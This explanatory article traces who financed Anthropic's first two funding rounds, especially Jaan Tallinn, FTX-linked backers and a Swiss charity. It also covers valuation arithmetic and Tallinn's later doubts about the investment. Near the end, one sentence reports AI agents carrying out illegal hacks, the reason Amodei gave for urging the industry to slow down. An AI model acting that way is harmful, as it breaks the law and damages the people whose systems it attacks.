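# The safety-motivated investors who financed Anthropic in 2021 and 2022

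## The two funding rounds and who took part

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that develops the Claude language models. Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it in early 2021. It paid for its early work largely by selling shares to outside investors in two rounds. The first, called the Series A, raised $124 million in May 2021, and the second, the Series B, raised $580 million in April 2022.

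Much of the money came from people and organizations who said they feared advanced AI. They worried most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Several also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. They were investing in a company that planned to build the kind of system they worried about, and they have since had to explain why to critics and sometimes to one another.

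Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to a passage from its stock market prospectus quoted on the blog thezvi. The two early rounds make up half of one percent of that total. But when the second round closed, the company had only about 40 people, in one office.

Anthropic's founders included the siblings Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president, as well as Jack Clark and Jared Kaplan. They left OpenAI after a bitter dispute with its management and said they wanted to put safety first. The Financial Times covered the first round under the headline "Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism." The EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, cites the article in its entry on Anthropic. The company's own announcement listed the team's earlier research, including GPT-3 (the language model OpenAI released in 2020) and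 a method of training AI systems on human preferences, but did not mention OpenAI or the dispute.

Anthropic (2021) announced its Series A on May 28, 2021, and named Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the lead investor. It announced its Series B eleven months later and named Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as the lead. The company gave no valuation in either announcement. The fullest figures are in *Anthropic stock*, a page by Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies. Forge estimates valuations from certificates of incorporation, the legal filings that set out a company's classes of shares. The Estonian business daily Äripäev has also reported a valuation for the first round, and a lower one is attributed to PitchBook, a data firm. The exact share prices and the date of the second announcement are from Notice.co (2024), which tracks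 private stock.

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 28, 2021 | April 29, 2022 |
| Sum raised | $124 million | $580 million |
| Lead investor | Jaan Tallinn | Sam Bankman-Fried |
| Other named participants | James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt, "and others" | Caroline Ellison, Jim McClave, Nishad Singh, Jaan Tallinn, Center for Emerging Risk Research |
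| Price per share | $2.57 | $11.23 |
| Reported valuation, new money included | $623 million (Forge, Äripäev); $461 million (PitchBook) | $4.02 billion (Forge), counting money that came in after April 2022 |

### How a share round works

In a priced round, the company and its lead investor first agree on a pre-money valuation, which is what the business is worth before new money arrives. They divide it by the number of existing shares to get a price per share. The company then creates new shares and sells them at that price to the lead and any other investors. The post-money valuation is the pre-money valuation plus the cash raised.

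Forge records 48,574,420 new shares in the Series A, and Notice.co gives the price as $2.5656 per share, for a total of $124.6 million. Subtracting that from Forge's post-money valuation of $623.1 million leaves a pre-money valuation of about $498.5 million, or roughly 194.3 million shares at the same price. The sale brought the total to about 242.9 million shares. The existing shareholders' combined stake fell from 100 to 80 percent, and the new investors together held the other 20 percent.

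The fall in the earlier holders' percentage is called dilution, and it happens to the new investors too in the next round. Someone with exactly 1 percent of Anthropic after the Series A held about 2.4 million shares. Forge's figures for the Series B imply a total of about 358 million shares, so the same holding had shrunk to about 0.68 percent. Its value had risen from $6.2 million to $27 million because the share price had more than quadrupled. Investors usually accept dilution for that reason, but the higher price doesn't make up for the smaller percentage if they bought shares partly in the hope of a say in the company. When an Estonian outlet asked Tallinn about his holding in 2025, he said that several rounds since the Series A had considerably diluted the stake of his investment firm, Metaplanet, Äripäev reported.

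Investors in both rounds got the usual financial terms of venture capital, whatever their reasons for buying. According to Forge, each share converts into one common share, and in a sale or winding-up its holder has a claim to the original price ahead of common stockholders.

### The disputed valuation

The Series A investors bought 27 percent of the company for their $124 million if the lower valuation of $461 million is right, and 20 percent if Forge's figure is. The two valuations still differ if the lower one is pre-money, because adding the new cash raises it to only about $585 million.

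The obvious place to look for an answer is the prospectus that Anthropic filed on October 26, 2026, ahead of its stock market listing, and the share prices connected with it help somewhat. Protos' article on the filing, *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*, gives prices of $5.61, $14.10, $25.91 and $58.90 for the rounds from March 2025 onward, adjusted for a ten-for-one split in September 2026. Forge's unadjusted prices for the main share class in the same four rounds are $56.09, $140.97, $259.14 and $589.01, which match to the cent when divided by ten. This is a reason to trust Forge's prices in general, and Notice.co's figure also matches its 2021 price.

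But nobody seems to dispute the price. A valuation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so at $2.5656 a share the lower valuation implies about 180 million shares and Forge's implies 243 million. The 63 million difference could be stock that Anthropic had set aside for employees but not yet handed out, if one firm counted it and the other didn't. Confirming that guess would require the company's share count from May 2021, because the share prices in the prospectus aren't enough.

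The higher figure is better supported, with two reservations. Äripäev's number matches Forge's to the nearest million and may come from the same filing, in which case it is not independent evidence. Forge's numbers also put the new shares at 20.00 percent of the total, which is suspiciously round. Tallinn and the founders may have agreed on a fifth, or Forge, which describes its valuations as estimates, may have used a standard assumption where the certificate did not specify the total.

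Forge dates the Series B to February 2023, includes Google's venture arm among the investors and puts the sum at $981.5 million, about $400 million more than Anthropic announced. The extra money apparently came from Google later, at the same share price. Without it, the valuation immediately after the April 2022 round comes to around $3.6 billion.

### Investors who "support us in this mission"

In the first announcement, Dario Amodei said he was "thrilled to be working with investors that support us in this mission." He described the mission as making research advances that would allow more capable, general and reliable AI systems, then deploying those systems in a way that benefits people. Anthropic described safety in technical terms, calling for steerable, interpretable and robust systems, and did not mention extinction or catastrophe. Amodei did not claim to have turned away investors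 over their views. He said the company expected to focus on research for the time being, which suggested that revenue would not come early.

The second announcement has no comparable remark about the investors. In it, Daniela Amodei spoke of making sure Anthropic had "the culture and governance" to develop safe systems as it grew, and the company said it would spend the money on large-scale experimental infrastructure.

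It is hard to say how far the founders chose these backers and how far they accepted whoever was willing to invest. Newcomer, a publication on the venture capital business, reported in October 2026 that venture firms passed on Anthropic for years because they thought its unusual structure and fixation on safety made it a bad bet, which suggests the founders had fairly few investors to choose from. One of Newcomer's sources also said that Anthropic told investors it wanted to keep every venture firm below 2 percent of the company, so that no single investor had outsized control, and none is above that limit today. This is some evidence that Anthropic was selective, but it comes from one unnamed person and concerns the size of stakes, not whether Anthropic tested investors' beliefs.

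Three of the named individuals (Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz) had said publicly that advanced AI could end in catastrophe, and had put money into preventing it. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, provides most of the funding for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

Anthropic gave no motive for Eric Schmidt or James McClave beyond Amodei's general remark about the mission. Business Standard's *Who are the key investors backing AI startup Anthropic ahead of IPO?* reports that Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, invested his own money. He has also funded the AI company of Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the language models that Anthropic builds, so he seems to back AI ventures of many kinds. McClave, who invested in both rounds, is listed as James in the first announcement and Jim in the second, and is by far the least visible of the repeat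 investors. Both men may well have had safety in mind, but their being listed as investors is not evidence of it.

Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh joined only in the second round. Both worked for Bankman-Fried. Ellison helped run Alameda Research, the trading firm he had founded before FTX, and Singh was in charge of engineering at FTX. Anthropic did not break down the round's $580 million, but Bankman-Fried's side contributed about $500 million, so everyone else contributed roughly $80 million. It is hard to treat Ellison and Singh as having judged Anthropic independently when their employer was investing so much.

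The identities of the "others" in the Series A remain uncertain. Forge names a dozen more investors, including Y Combinator and Breakthrough Energy Ventures. But it counts McClave twice, once under each first name, so the list looks compiled from several databases without much checking. Anthropic has confirmed only the five names in its announcement, and the amount each of them paid is not public.

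### The Center for Emerging Risk Research

One repeat investor was the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a Swiss charity founded in 2019. It changed its name to Polaris Ventures in July 2022 and now operates as Macroscopic Ventures, so accounts of Anthropic's history use three names for the same shareholder.

At the time of the two rounds, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum described the purpose of the Center for Emerging Risk Research as improving the quality of life of future generations. The center funded research on artificial intelligence, game theory, population ethics, and peace and conflict, among other fields. In early May 2021, the month of the Series A, it committed $15 million to the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports work on getting AI systems to cooperate with one another and with people. That September it promised Carnegie Mellon University $3 million for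 a laboratory on the same subject.

The current entry, EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, is more explicit about catastrophe. It lists the aims as reducing existential risks from conflict, preventing catastrophic misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and improving the welfare of AI systems themselves. On that description, the charity belongs with Tallinn and Moskovitz among the investors who worried about existential risk, though with a different emphasis, on conflict and cruelty. However, the wording is from 2026, so it can't all be assumed to apply to 2021.

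The charity's money came largely from FTX. Ruairi Donnelly, who co-founded the charity, was one of the first employees at Alameda and became chief of staff at FTX when the exchange opened in 2019. FTX was issuing a digital token, FTT, and let early staff buy it at 5 cents before public trading began at $1. *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices*, the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says Donnelly asked FTX to pay $562,000 of his salary in tokens, about 11.2 million at the 5-cent price, and had the company send them to the charity as a grant. The charity made millions of dollars selling tokens while he still worked at FTX. Most of its wealth came from that one transfer, according to CryptoPotato, which was also relaying the Journal.

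How much the tokens brought in is less clear. CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* reports that the charity sold them for $1 in 2019 and 2020 and netted $150 million. These figures conflict, because 11.2 million tokens at $1 each would bring in only $11.2 million. If the total is right, the average price was above $13, and the charity must have sold many of the tokens after the price had risen. The charity's reported assets are consistent with a later and larger gain. The EA Forum entry puts them at around $45 million in late 2020, $350 million in late May 2021 and $550 million that September, mostly in forms that were hard to sell. By July 2022, after the cryptocurrency market had fallen, they were down to about $200 million.

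When FTX went bankrupt, about $30 million of the charity's money was still in an account on the exchange, and the charity went to court to recover it. The origin of the tokens then became a legal question. In a statement published by his firm, Mintz, as *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, Donnelly's lawyer said the tokens were his client's unpaid wages and had never been FTX's funds. He added that nobody had accused Donnelly of misconduct.

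Bankman-Fried took no part in the Series A, but the charity CERR did, and it owed most of its wealth to FTX's token, whose value depended on the exchange. In the Series B, four of the six named investors had made much of their money through FTX or Alameda: Bankman-Fried himself, Ellison, Singh and CERR. It is not documented whether CERR paid for its Anthropic shares with the proceeds of token sales in particular, but it had few other large sources of money on record.

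CERR, a charity, has not publicly explained either of its share purchases. It may have had a financial motive, since shares can rise in value and pay for more grants later, while money given as a grant is gone. It may also have hoped that safety-minded owners would steady the company, or wanted to help a laboratory whose research it approved of. Today it treats investing as part of its charitable work. In its self-description on Impactpool's *Macroscopic Ventures*, a listing on a recruitment site, it says that it deploys up to $100 million a year in "grants and investments," without separating the two.

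There is also little public information about what became of the shares. The charity has not disclosed how many it bought. The EA Forum entry mentions the two rounds only as "past investments," which could mean that the charity has sold its shares, or only that it bought them some time ago, since the entry's previous sentence uses "past grants" for money already given. The charity gave away around $30 million in 2025, but no public source shows whether any of that came from selling Anthropic stock.

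## Why Jaan Tallinn led the first round

When Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A in May 2021, he had worried about advanced AI for about twelve years and had invested in it for most of that time. He made such investments to displace less worried investors, and to know the people building AI and be able to talk to them. There is little evidence about what would have happened without him at Anthropic, so it is unclear whether he displaced anyone there.

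### From Skype to DeepMind

Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who studied theoretical physics. He and two former classmates wrote the software for Kazaa, a file-sharing network, and then for Skype, which eBay bought in 2005 for $2.6 billion, according to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*.

In 2007 or 2008, while still at Skype, Tallinn came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and was warning that machines smarter than people could end humanity. Tallinn told the story in April 2026 on physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold. He wrote software to put the essays in order, concluded that Yudkowsky could write faster than Tallinn could read, and sent him an unsolicited email. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that they met in March 2009 at a restaurant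 at San Francisco airport and talked for four hours. Tallinn had been skeptical, but he came away sure that this would be the most important topic in the world.

Tallinn already feared what a company like DeepMind might build when he invested in it. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, was founded in 2010, a year after the airport meeting. Kahn (2020), in the Fortune profile *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, instead writes that the investment first set off his fears.

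Ámbito's *De alertar sobre los peligros de la IA a amasar una fortuna* reports that Tallinn invested in DeepMind's second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 percent. He also sat on its board. The speaker's biography in *jaan tallinn fireside chat 2020* describes him as a former "investor director", which usually means a director who represents the investors. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for $650 million, which made 1 percent worth about $6.5 million. The sale also showed how easily an early investor can lose this kind of access, since a buyer of the whole company buys out the early shareholders too, and a holder of 1 percent can't stop it.

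Tallinn has known Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, since about 2011. On Manifold he said that Hassabis's strategy for a while was to build a comfortable lead in AI, then stop and use the time to make the technology safer. Tallinn said this didn't work once OpenAI, and then Anthropic and xAI, existed, because people and ideas move between the companies and none of them gets far ahead. By his own account, then, Anthropic helped to undo the strategy of another company he had backed. Its share of the responsibility is probably small, since OpenAI had been competing with DeepMind for years by 2021, but adding another serious laboratory made the strategy harder to revive.

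### The approach to Amodei

Tallinn got to know Dario Amodei through MIRI, according to Semafor. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*, which relays a CNBC report, says it was through effective altruism. Both accounts are probably right, because the two circles overlap so much.

While Amodei worked at OpenAI, Tallinn met regularly with him and others there and offered to pay for the company's safety research. Semafor reports that Tallinn ended up putting no money into OpenAI, although Kahn counts him among its early backers. Semafor's account is more specific, and Tallinn gave an interview for it.

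Tallinn did fund safety work alone at Faculty, a London machine-learning company in which he held just under 9 percent. Kahn reports that he donated cryptocurrency worth about $750,000 to Faculty in two installments, in 2018 and 2020, to support research on making AI systems fair, private, robust and explainable. The donation helped the company hire several safety specialists. At Anthropic, by contrast, he bought shares, and money from a share sale normally goes into a company's general funds, where it can pay for a larger model as easily as for a safety team.

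During the pandemic, Tallinn heard that Amodei was leaving OpenAI to start his own company and contacted him immediately, according to Semafor. CzechCrunch instead reports that Tallinn was among the first people the founders approached. Both accounts could be true if the two sides contacted each other at about the same time, but Semafor had spoken to Tallinn. He wouldn't say what he and Amodei discussed.

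Tallinn told Semafor that he had been torn, because it was "great to have this safety-focused thing," but "this is proliferation." Proliferation usually refers to the spread of nuclear weapons, and Tallinn has cited the effort to contain them as a sign that people can hold back a dangerous technology. Applied to AI, it meant that another well-funded laboratory might increase competition and so speed up development, however careful its founders were.

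Tallinn doesn't seem to have invested for profit. People familiar with the investment told CNBC that he did not expect the venture to become profitable, NDTV Profit reports. These sources are anonymous and their account flatters him, but it is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it would concentrate on research for the time being. Tallinn has since described a policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety. If the account is right, that policy does little to explain this investment, because he didn't expect large proceeds from it.

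Forbes estimates that Tallinn invested about $60 million in Anthropic over the two rounds through his investment firm, Metaplanet, according to CzechCrunch. That is about 7 percent of a 2019 estimate of his fortune, $900 million, though he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency, which had risen steeply since then. In 2023 Semafor put his startup investments at more than $100 million across more than 100 companies, so Anthropic was probably by far the largest of them. Rzeczpospolita's *Estoński miliarder przewidział potęgę Anthropic* reports that he invested $124 million in the first round, but that was the total from all investors. How he divided the $60 million between the rounds is not public. Even if he had invested all of it in the first, other investors would have supplied at least $64 million.

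### A voice, and a place in the round

Tallinn told Semafor, "My philosophy has been that I want to displace money that doesn't care." He meant taking a place that another investor would have filled, so that the company ends up with the same amount of money but a different owner.

The investors Tallinn had in mind were mainly venture capitalists. He has written that they are so used to startups doing good that they don't consider AI an exception, and that doubting this makes it harder for them to raise money themselves. Tallinn would not push for revenue and early product releases, as such an investor might.

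The importance of this is easy to overstate. By Forge's figures, the new Series A investors together held about a fifth of Anthropic, so a venture firm in Tallinn's place could not have outvoted the founders either. It might still have had influence through a board seat, through advice, or because the company would need more money in a year or two. But Tallinn thinks the founders were already wary of that influence and did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy.

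He also invested for access. He told Äripäev that he tries to invest in AI companies simply so that he can be there and talk to people, CzechCrunch reports. That doesn't require a large stake or a company that does what he asks. He had a board seat at DeepMind, but he said on Manifold that he deliberately avoided one at Anthropic because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns on AI risk. He argued for someone he trusted to join the board instead.

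Tallinn could not have had the full benefit of both aims. If other investors would readily have replaced all of his money, then he did nothing to speed Anthropic up, but the company could also have done without him and had no need to listen to him. If nobody would have replaced it, he had real bargaining power in 2021, but he was also funding the proliferation he feared. He could have had access without bargaining power, because people often listen to someone they like and respect, and he and Amodei had known each other for years, but that access would have depended on goodwill. Tallinn seems to accept this. He said on Manifold that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

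### The displacement argument in numbers

Before investing, Tallinn asked Amodei to look for offers from venture capital funds, according to Ámbito. He wanted to take another investor's place without adding resources that would accelerate AI.

Ámbito gives no source for this anecdote. Its figures for what Tallinn paid and what he still owns match those CzechCrunch credits to Forbes, so the anecdote may come from Forbes too. It is plausible, because someone with his philosophy would want to know whether Anthropic could manage without him. A firm offer from a venture fund normally states a sum and a price, and an offer for the whole round would have been close to proof that it could. But Ámbito doesn't report whether Amodei looked for such an offer or what he found. Tallinn has said that Anthropic could have raised an equivalent amount elsewhere, "perhaps even at a better valuation." That would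 make sense if he had seen a rival offer, though he didn't claim he had.

Suppose Tallinn invested an amount *I*, and other people would have supplied a fraction *d* of it if he had stayed out. He then displaced *d* × *I* of their money and added (1 − *d*) × *I*. The table shows both amounts for the Forbes estimate of $60 million, using illustrative values of *d* because nobody has measured the real one.

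| Fraction others would have supplied (*d*) | Money displaced | Money added | Added money as a share of the $704 million raised in both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | $0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | $48 million | $12 million | 1.7% |
| 0 | $0 | $60 million | 8.5% |

If *d* = 1, the charge of proliferation does not apply to Tallinn's money, because Anthropic would have been just as well funded without him. If *d* = 0, the displacement argument fails. Values in between are harder to judge because the charge and the argument both partly apply.

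Suppose that replacing a dollar from an investor indifferent to safety does an amount of good *b*, that adding a new dollar does an amount of harm *h*, and that *d* is the probability that the money would have come anyway. On these grounds alone, the investment is worth making if *d* × *b* is greater than (1 − *d*) × *h*, or equivalently if *d* is greater than *h* / (*b* + *h*). That means *d* has to be above 0.5 if the harm and the good are equal, and above 0.8 if an added dollar does four times as much harm as a replaced dollar does good. So someone who thinks that faster AI development is very dangerous, and that it matters little who holds a minority stake, needs to be nearly certain that the money would have come anyway. Tallinn has not published numbers for *b* and *h*, but he believes that faster development is very dangerous, so he should want *d* to be high.

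The calculation also assumes that the size of the round was fixed. If Amodei had taken money from both a venture fund and Tallinn, neither investment would have displaced the other. The assumption is reasonable because founders usually decide how much of the company they are willing to give up. But at a hypothetical valuation of $800 million, selling the same fifth would have raised $160 million, and Tallinn's involvement would have left Anthropic with less money.

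Tallinn's effect also depends on whose money he displaced. He called it "money that doesn't care," but if he had declined, investors who cared about the same things he did might have filled some of the gap. Dustin Moskovitz and the Center for Emerging Risk Research were already in the first round, and either might have bought more. Bankman-Fried's side might have done the same in the second round. If half of the $48 million in the middle row of the table would have come from investors like these, Tallinn displaced only $24 million of money from indifferent investors, and he still added $12 million.

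*d* also doesn't cover timing. A venture firm might have invested the same amount six months later, after more meetings and more doubts about the company's structure. In that case, Tallinn added no money overall but gave the company a six-month head start, and speed was what worried him. A venture firm that loses its place in the round can also invest its money in another AI company, which would be another form of proliferation.

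### Would venture firms have paid?

Tallinn is confident that *d* was high. Years later he defended the investment in an online exchange with Remmelt Ellen, a critic who thinks people worried about AI should have coordinated to keep another such developer from starting. Tallinn argued that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. In most alternative histories he could imagine, venture capitalists funded Anthropic from the beginning, as they had several other companies that came out of OpenAI.

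Ellen had doubted this. He thought Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and harder still if the wider community of people worried about AI had turned against it. He acknowledged that opposing the company would have alienated its founders, and that the community would have lost influence over them and any financial return. Tallinn replied that the company would certainly have found equivalent funding. Ellen then largely conceded the point about money, saying venture capitalists were probably interested enough, even the year before ChatGPT, for Anthropic to have raised a few hundred million dollars.

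That concession adds little evidence. Ellen was relying on Tallinn, who was closer to the events but also had an investment to justify, and neither of them named a particular firm or offer. The value of Tallinn's comparison with other OpenAI offshoots depends on when they raised money. Investors were rushing into AI after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so money raised then is weak evidence about the spring of 2021. That includes the $300 million that Google put into Anthropic, which Semafor described as recent in 2023.

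According to Newcomer's history of the shareholdings, venture firms passed on Anthropic "for years." If so, Tallinn may have been wrong about how easily they would have invested without him. Newcomer gives no dates and names no rounds. Anthropic was founded in early 2021, so the most natural reading is that the refusals began with the Series A or soon after and continued through the Series B. But the phrase could also refer mainly to 2022 and later, when the company needed much larger sums and had a longer record that investors might dislike.

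Even on the first reading, Newcomer and Tallinn don't flatly contradict each other. Dozens of firms can turn a company down while two or three are eager, and a few large funds could have supplied $124 million. Raising the round from venture firms would have been harder if Anthropic was already trying to keep each of them below 2 percent. At Forge's valuation of $623 million, a 2 percent stake cost about $12.5 million, so filling the whole round would have taken at least ten willing firms. Replacing Tallinn alone would have taken about five if he had spent his entire $60 million in that round. But Newcomer doesn't date the 2 percent goal either, and a founder short of money could have dropped it.

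Anthropic named no conventional venture firm in either announcement, which could mean that the firms refused or that the founders preferred other backers, as Tallinn believes. That preference is a problem for his own estimate, because a high *d* requires both venture firms that were willing to invest and founders who were willing to accept them. Founders who disliked the profit motive might have chosen to raise less and grow more slowly.

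*d* was probably well above zero. Amodei and his colleagues had built GPT-3, so someone else would very likely have paid for a share of their next venture. A value close to 1 is much harder to support, because it rests mostly on Tallinn's word, which Newcomer's sources give some reason to doubt. Evidence of an actual offer from 2021, with a sum and a date, would do more to settle the question than anything either side has produced.

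### Recruiting and endorsement

Tallinn said it was plausible, though unclear to him, that Anthropic recruited its first employees more easily because it could point to "aligned" investors, meaning ones who shared the founders' concern about AI. Neither he nor Ellen gave an example of anyone who joined for that reason.

Tallinn argued on Manifold that AI executives who acknowledge the danger have more legitimacy with their own staff, because many capable researchers share the worry. He thinks dismissing the danger costs money, and cited as partial evidence the billions that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg ended up paying for talent. Backers who acknowledge the danger may also give a company legitimacy with its staff, though to a lesser extent. Anthropic publicized its backers in the Series A announcement.

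But anyone who feared AI and was choosing an employer in 2021 already had a reason to pick Anthropic, given why its founders had left OpenAI. The lead investor's name probably mattered much less. If it did attract even a few good researchers, though, Tallinn sped the company up in a way that no venture firm could have, and this would be true even if *d* were exactly 1.

Tallinn later wrote that the prospect of appearing to endorse Anthropic had given him pause. Around the time of the investment, he had a call about it with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI. He did not say what they advised.

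## How Tallinn later judged the investment

In interviews and posts since 2023, Tallinn has given up much of the original case for investing in Anthropic, though he has not called the investment a mistake. He concluded in 2023 that his attempt to steer AI companies had failed, and in 2026 he said he had little say at Anthropic. He still argues that the proceeds can pay for safety work, but he says he is unsure whether such investments do more good than harm.

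### "Plan A failed"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn co-founded, published an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on their most advanced systems for six months. Anthropic and other AI laboratories Tallinn had funded did not sign it. He told Semafor the next month that he was disappointed. "Plan A failed," he said, and complained of a "dissonance" between the companies' private concern and their public efforts to avoid doing anything about it.

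Tallinn's Plan A was to steer AI development as an investor, by taking the place of investors indifferent to safety and getting to know the founders. The founders of a company like Anthropic already shared his fears, so he could hope they would act on them when it mattered, even if doing so hurt the business somewhat. The letter was an early public test of whether they would.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Anthropic added in a statement that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety. That policy explains why Anthropic did not sign, but its leaders could still have called for a pause in their own words, and they took no position on one in the statement.

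Tallinn has since suggested that the letter's organizers did not expect companies to pause voluntarily. He said on Manifold in April 2026 that they chose six months partly to make it obvious that no pause was feasible without government intervention. If so, Anthropic's refusal surprised him less than his remarks to Semafor implied. But he gave this explanation three years later, and he sounded let down in 2023.

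He still thought well of Anthropic compared with its competitors. He told Semafor that it was "way more safety conscious than any of the labs that I've seen," and said it could have released its chatbot, Claude, much earlier but had held it back to deal with safety concerns. He also praised Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of constraining a model with a written set of principles. But he said the company was "dealing with dangerous stuff" and added, "I'm not sure if they should be. I'm not sure if anyone should be."

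Those views are consistent, but the first does little to justify the investment. Being the most careful laboratory is a reason to back Anthropic over OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why Tallinn should have backed any laboratory in 2021, when he could have backed none.

By then Tallinn wanted governments to cap the computing power that companies may use to train new models. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialized chips, so a regulator would have something to measure. A cap would also apply to every company and, unlike Plan A, wouldn't depend on founders' goodwill.

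### Good or bad, and how sure

In his public remarks in 2024, Tallinn talked more about Anthropic's standing than about whether he should have invested. That spring he told an interviewer that Anthropic was his most prominent AI investment and that people regarded it as a strong second in the world, according to Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025). In May, when the host of Manifold asked if he was the world's greatest AI investor, he said he didn't think so, and named DeepMind and Anthropic as the two notable investments in his portfolio.

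Tallinn went further in 2025, in the online exchange with Remmelt Ellen and others, when he addressed a criticism he often hears, that someone worried about AI shouldn't invest in it. He said critics usually imply, wrongly, that AI would not happen without him, or at least not nearly as fast. But he accepted the criticism as fair when applied to a policy that many people like him might follow, and not just to his own investment. One investor who steps aside may change nothing because another takes his place, but if everyone who fears AI reasons that way and invests, together they may supply a lot of the money.

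Tallinn said he was open to improving his policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, but he did not say he would stop. When he imagined a world in which he had declined to invest in Anthropic, he didn't find it "obviously better," though he allowed that the difference might still show up later.

Ellen had asked whether the safety work Tallinn's money supported made up for the extra competition it encouraged. Tallinn agreed that this was an open question and complained about "sign uncertainty," which he said comes up repeatedly when his grantmaking advisers debate what to fund. The term means not knowing whether an action will help or hurt, which can happen even when someone is confident that the effect will be large.

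Suppose an investment will either reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe by *m* percentage points, and the chance that it reduces the risk is *p*. The expected reduction is *p* × *m* − (1 − *p*) × *m*, or (2*p* − 1) × *m*. If *m* is 1, an investor who is 90 percent sure of helping can expect to reduce the risk by 0.8 points. At 55 percent the expected reduction is only 0.1 points, and at 45 percent the investor should expect to add 0.1 points. More influence means a larger *m*, which increases the expected harm when *p* is below one half. These numbers are illustrative, and Tallinn has not published his own.

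Anthropic's success doesn't show whether the investment did more good than harm. A larger Anthropic can do more safety research and set a more visible example, but it also puts more pressure on its competitors. On Manifold in 2026, Tallinn said that "sign uncertainties are everywhere," meaning that it is often unclear whether an action helps or harms. He gave the example of technical safety research, much of which has also helped companies build more capable systems. That weakens one of the better arguments for the investment, since safety research was a large part of what set Anthropic apart.

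Amodei raised the same problem with Tallinn in 2011, ten years before the Series A, on a phone call with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A transcript of the call appeared in a Wall Street Journal profile of Tallinn in early autumn 2026, which Estonia's public broadcaster, ERR, summarized in *WSJ kirjutab Jaan Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel*. Tallinn put his chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in double digits and compared his work to defusing a bomb. Amodei answered that there might not be a bomb, and that the actions they thought of as defusing it might be the most likely to set it off.

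"Not obviously better" is a modest defense, because Tallinn can show neither that investing improved matters nor that declining would have. A more cautious person might treat that uncertainty as a reason to stay out, since the possible harm would fall on everyone. Tallinn gives more weight to what he can do with the returns. He argues that his donations grow with his wealth and are needed most if AI advances quickly.

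### "Less and less voice"

In the April 2026 interview, Manifold's host asked Tallinn whether he had played a role in Anthropic's recent decision to delay the release of Mythos, its most capable model at the time. "Not directly," Tallinn said. He said individual stakeholders had "less and less voice" as the company grew, and events moved so fast that they were hard to follow from out of town.

That is a poor result for an investment he made partly for access. Delovye Vedomosti's *Финансируемый Яаном Таллинном ИИ-стартап начал сотрудничество с американской биржевой компанией* (2025) describes this access as sitting in kitchens and talking to people. He evidently talked to people, and he says he has good relationships with the heads of all the top AI companies, but he has not named a decision at Anthropic that went differently because of him. He seems to have had no more influence at DeepMind.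 ERR reports that Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a book about DeepMind, told the Journal that its founders didn't want to listen to Tallinn and didn't.

Tallinn was nevertheless more hopeful about Anthropic than he had been three years earlier. He called the Mythos delay the first serious counterexample to his belief that AI companies will not regulate themselves. He had also become more forgiving of the companies. Until then, he said, they hadn't had "much free will," because a company that slowed down alone would drop out of the race while the others continued.

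This is a good excuse for not pausing alone, but a weaker one for not backing the 2023 letter. The letter called for all developers to pause together, which a company trapped in a race has good reason to support.

Anthropic's leaders have since moved closer to the letter's position. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company suggested the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its peers worldwide agreed and someone could enforce the terms. In September, Amodei called on the industry to "slow the pace," according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*.

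There isn't much evidence that this was Plan A finally working. Amodei said he made the appeal because of how fast AI was improving and recent cases of AI agents carrying out illegal hacks. He and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had already called for a slowdown at Davos in January 2026. Tallinn welcomed that earlier call but claimed no credit for it.

### Around the listing

Tallinn made his last new public statement before Anthropic's stock market listing in the *Wall Street Journal* profile. "Unfortunately, I believe we are not taking this threat seriously enough," he said, according to ERR News's report on the profile, adding that people were racing to build a technology that could end humanity. His friends and colleagues defended the investment in the profile, repeating his earlier arguments.

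More recently, Rauno Miljand, the managing partner of Tallinn's investment firm, Metaplanet, told the Journal that it would be good if Anthropic failed and its value fell to zero, because that would probably mean nobody had reached superintelligence (AI more capable than people) and humanity had gained a few more years. He and Tallinn would therefore have reason to celebrate either way, ERR reports. But Anthropic could also fail because a competitor built superintelligence first, and then Tallinn would have neither the money nor the extra years.

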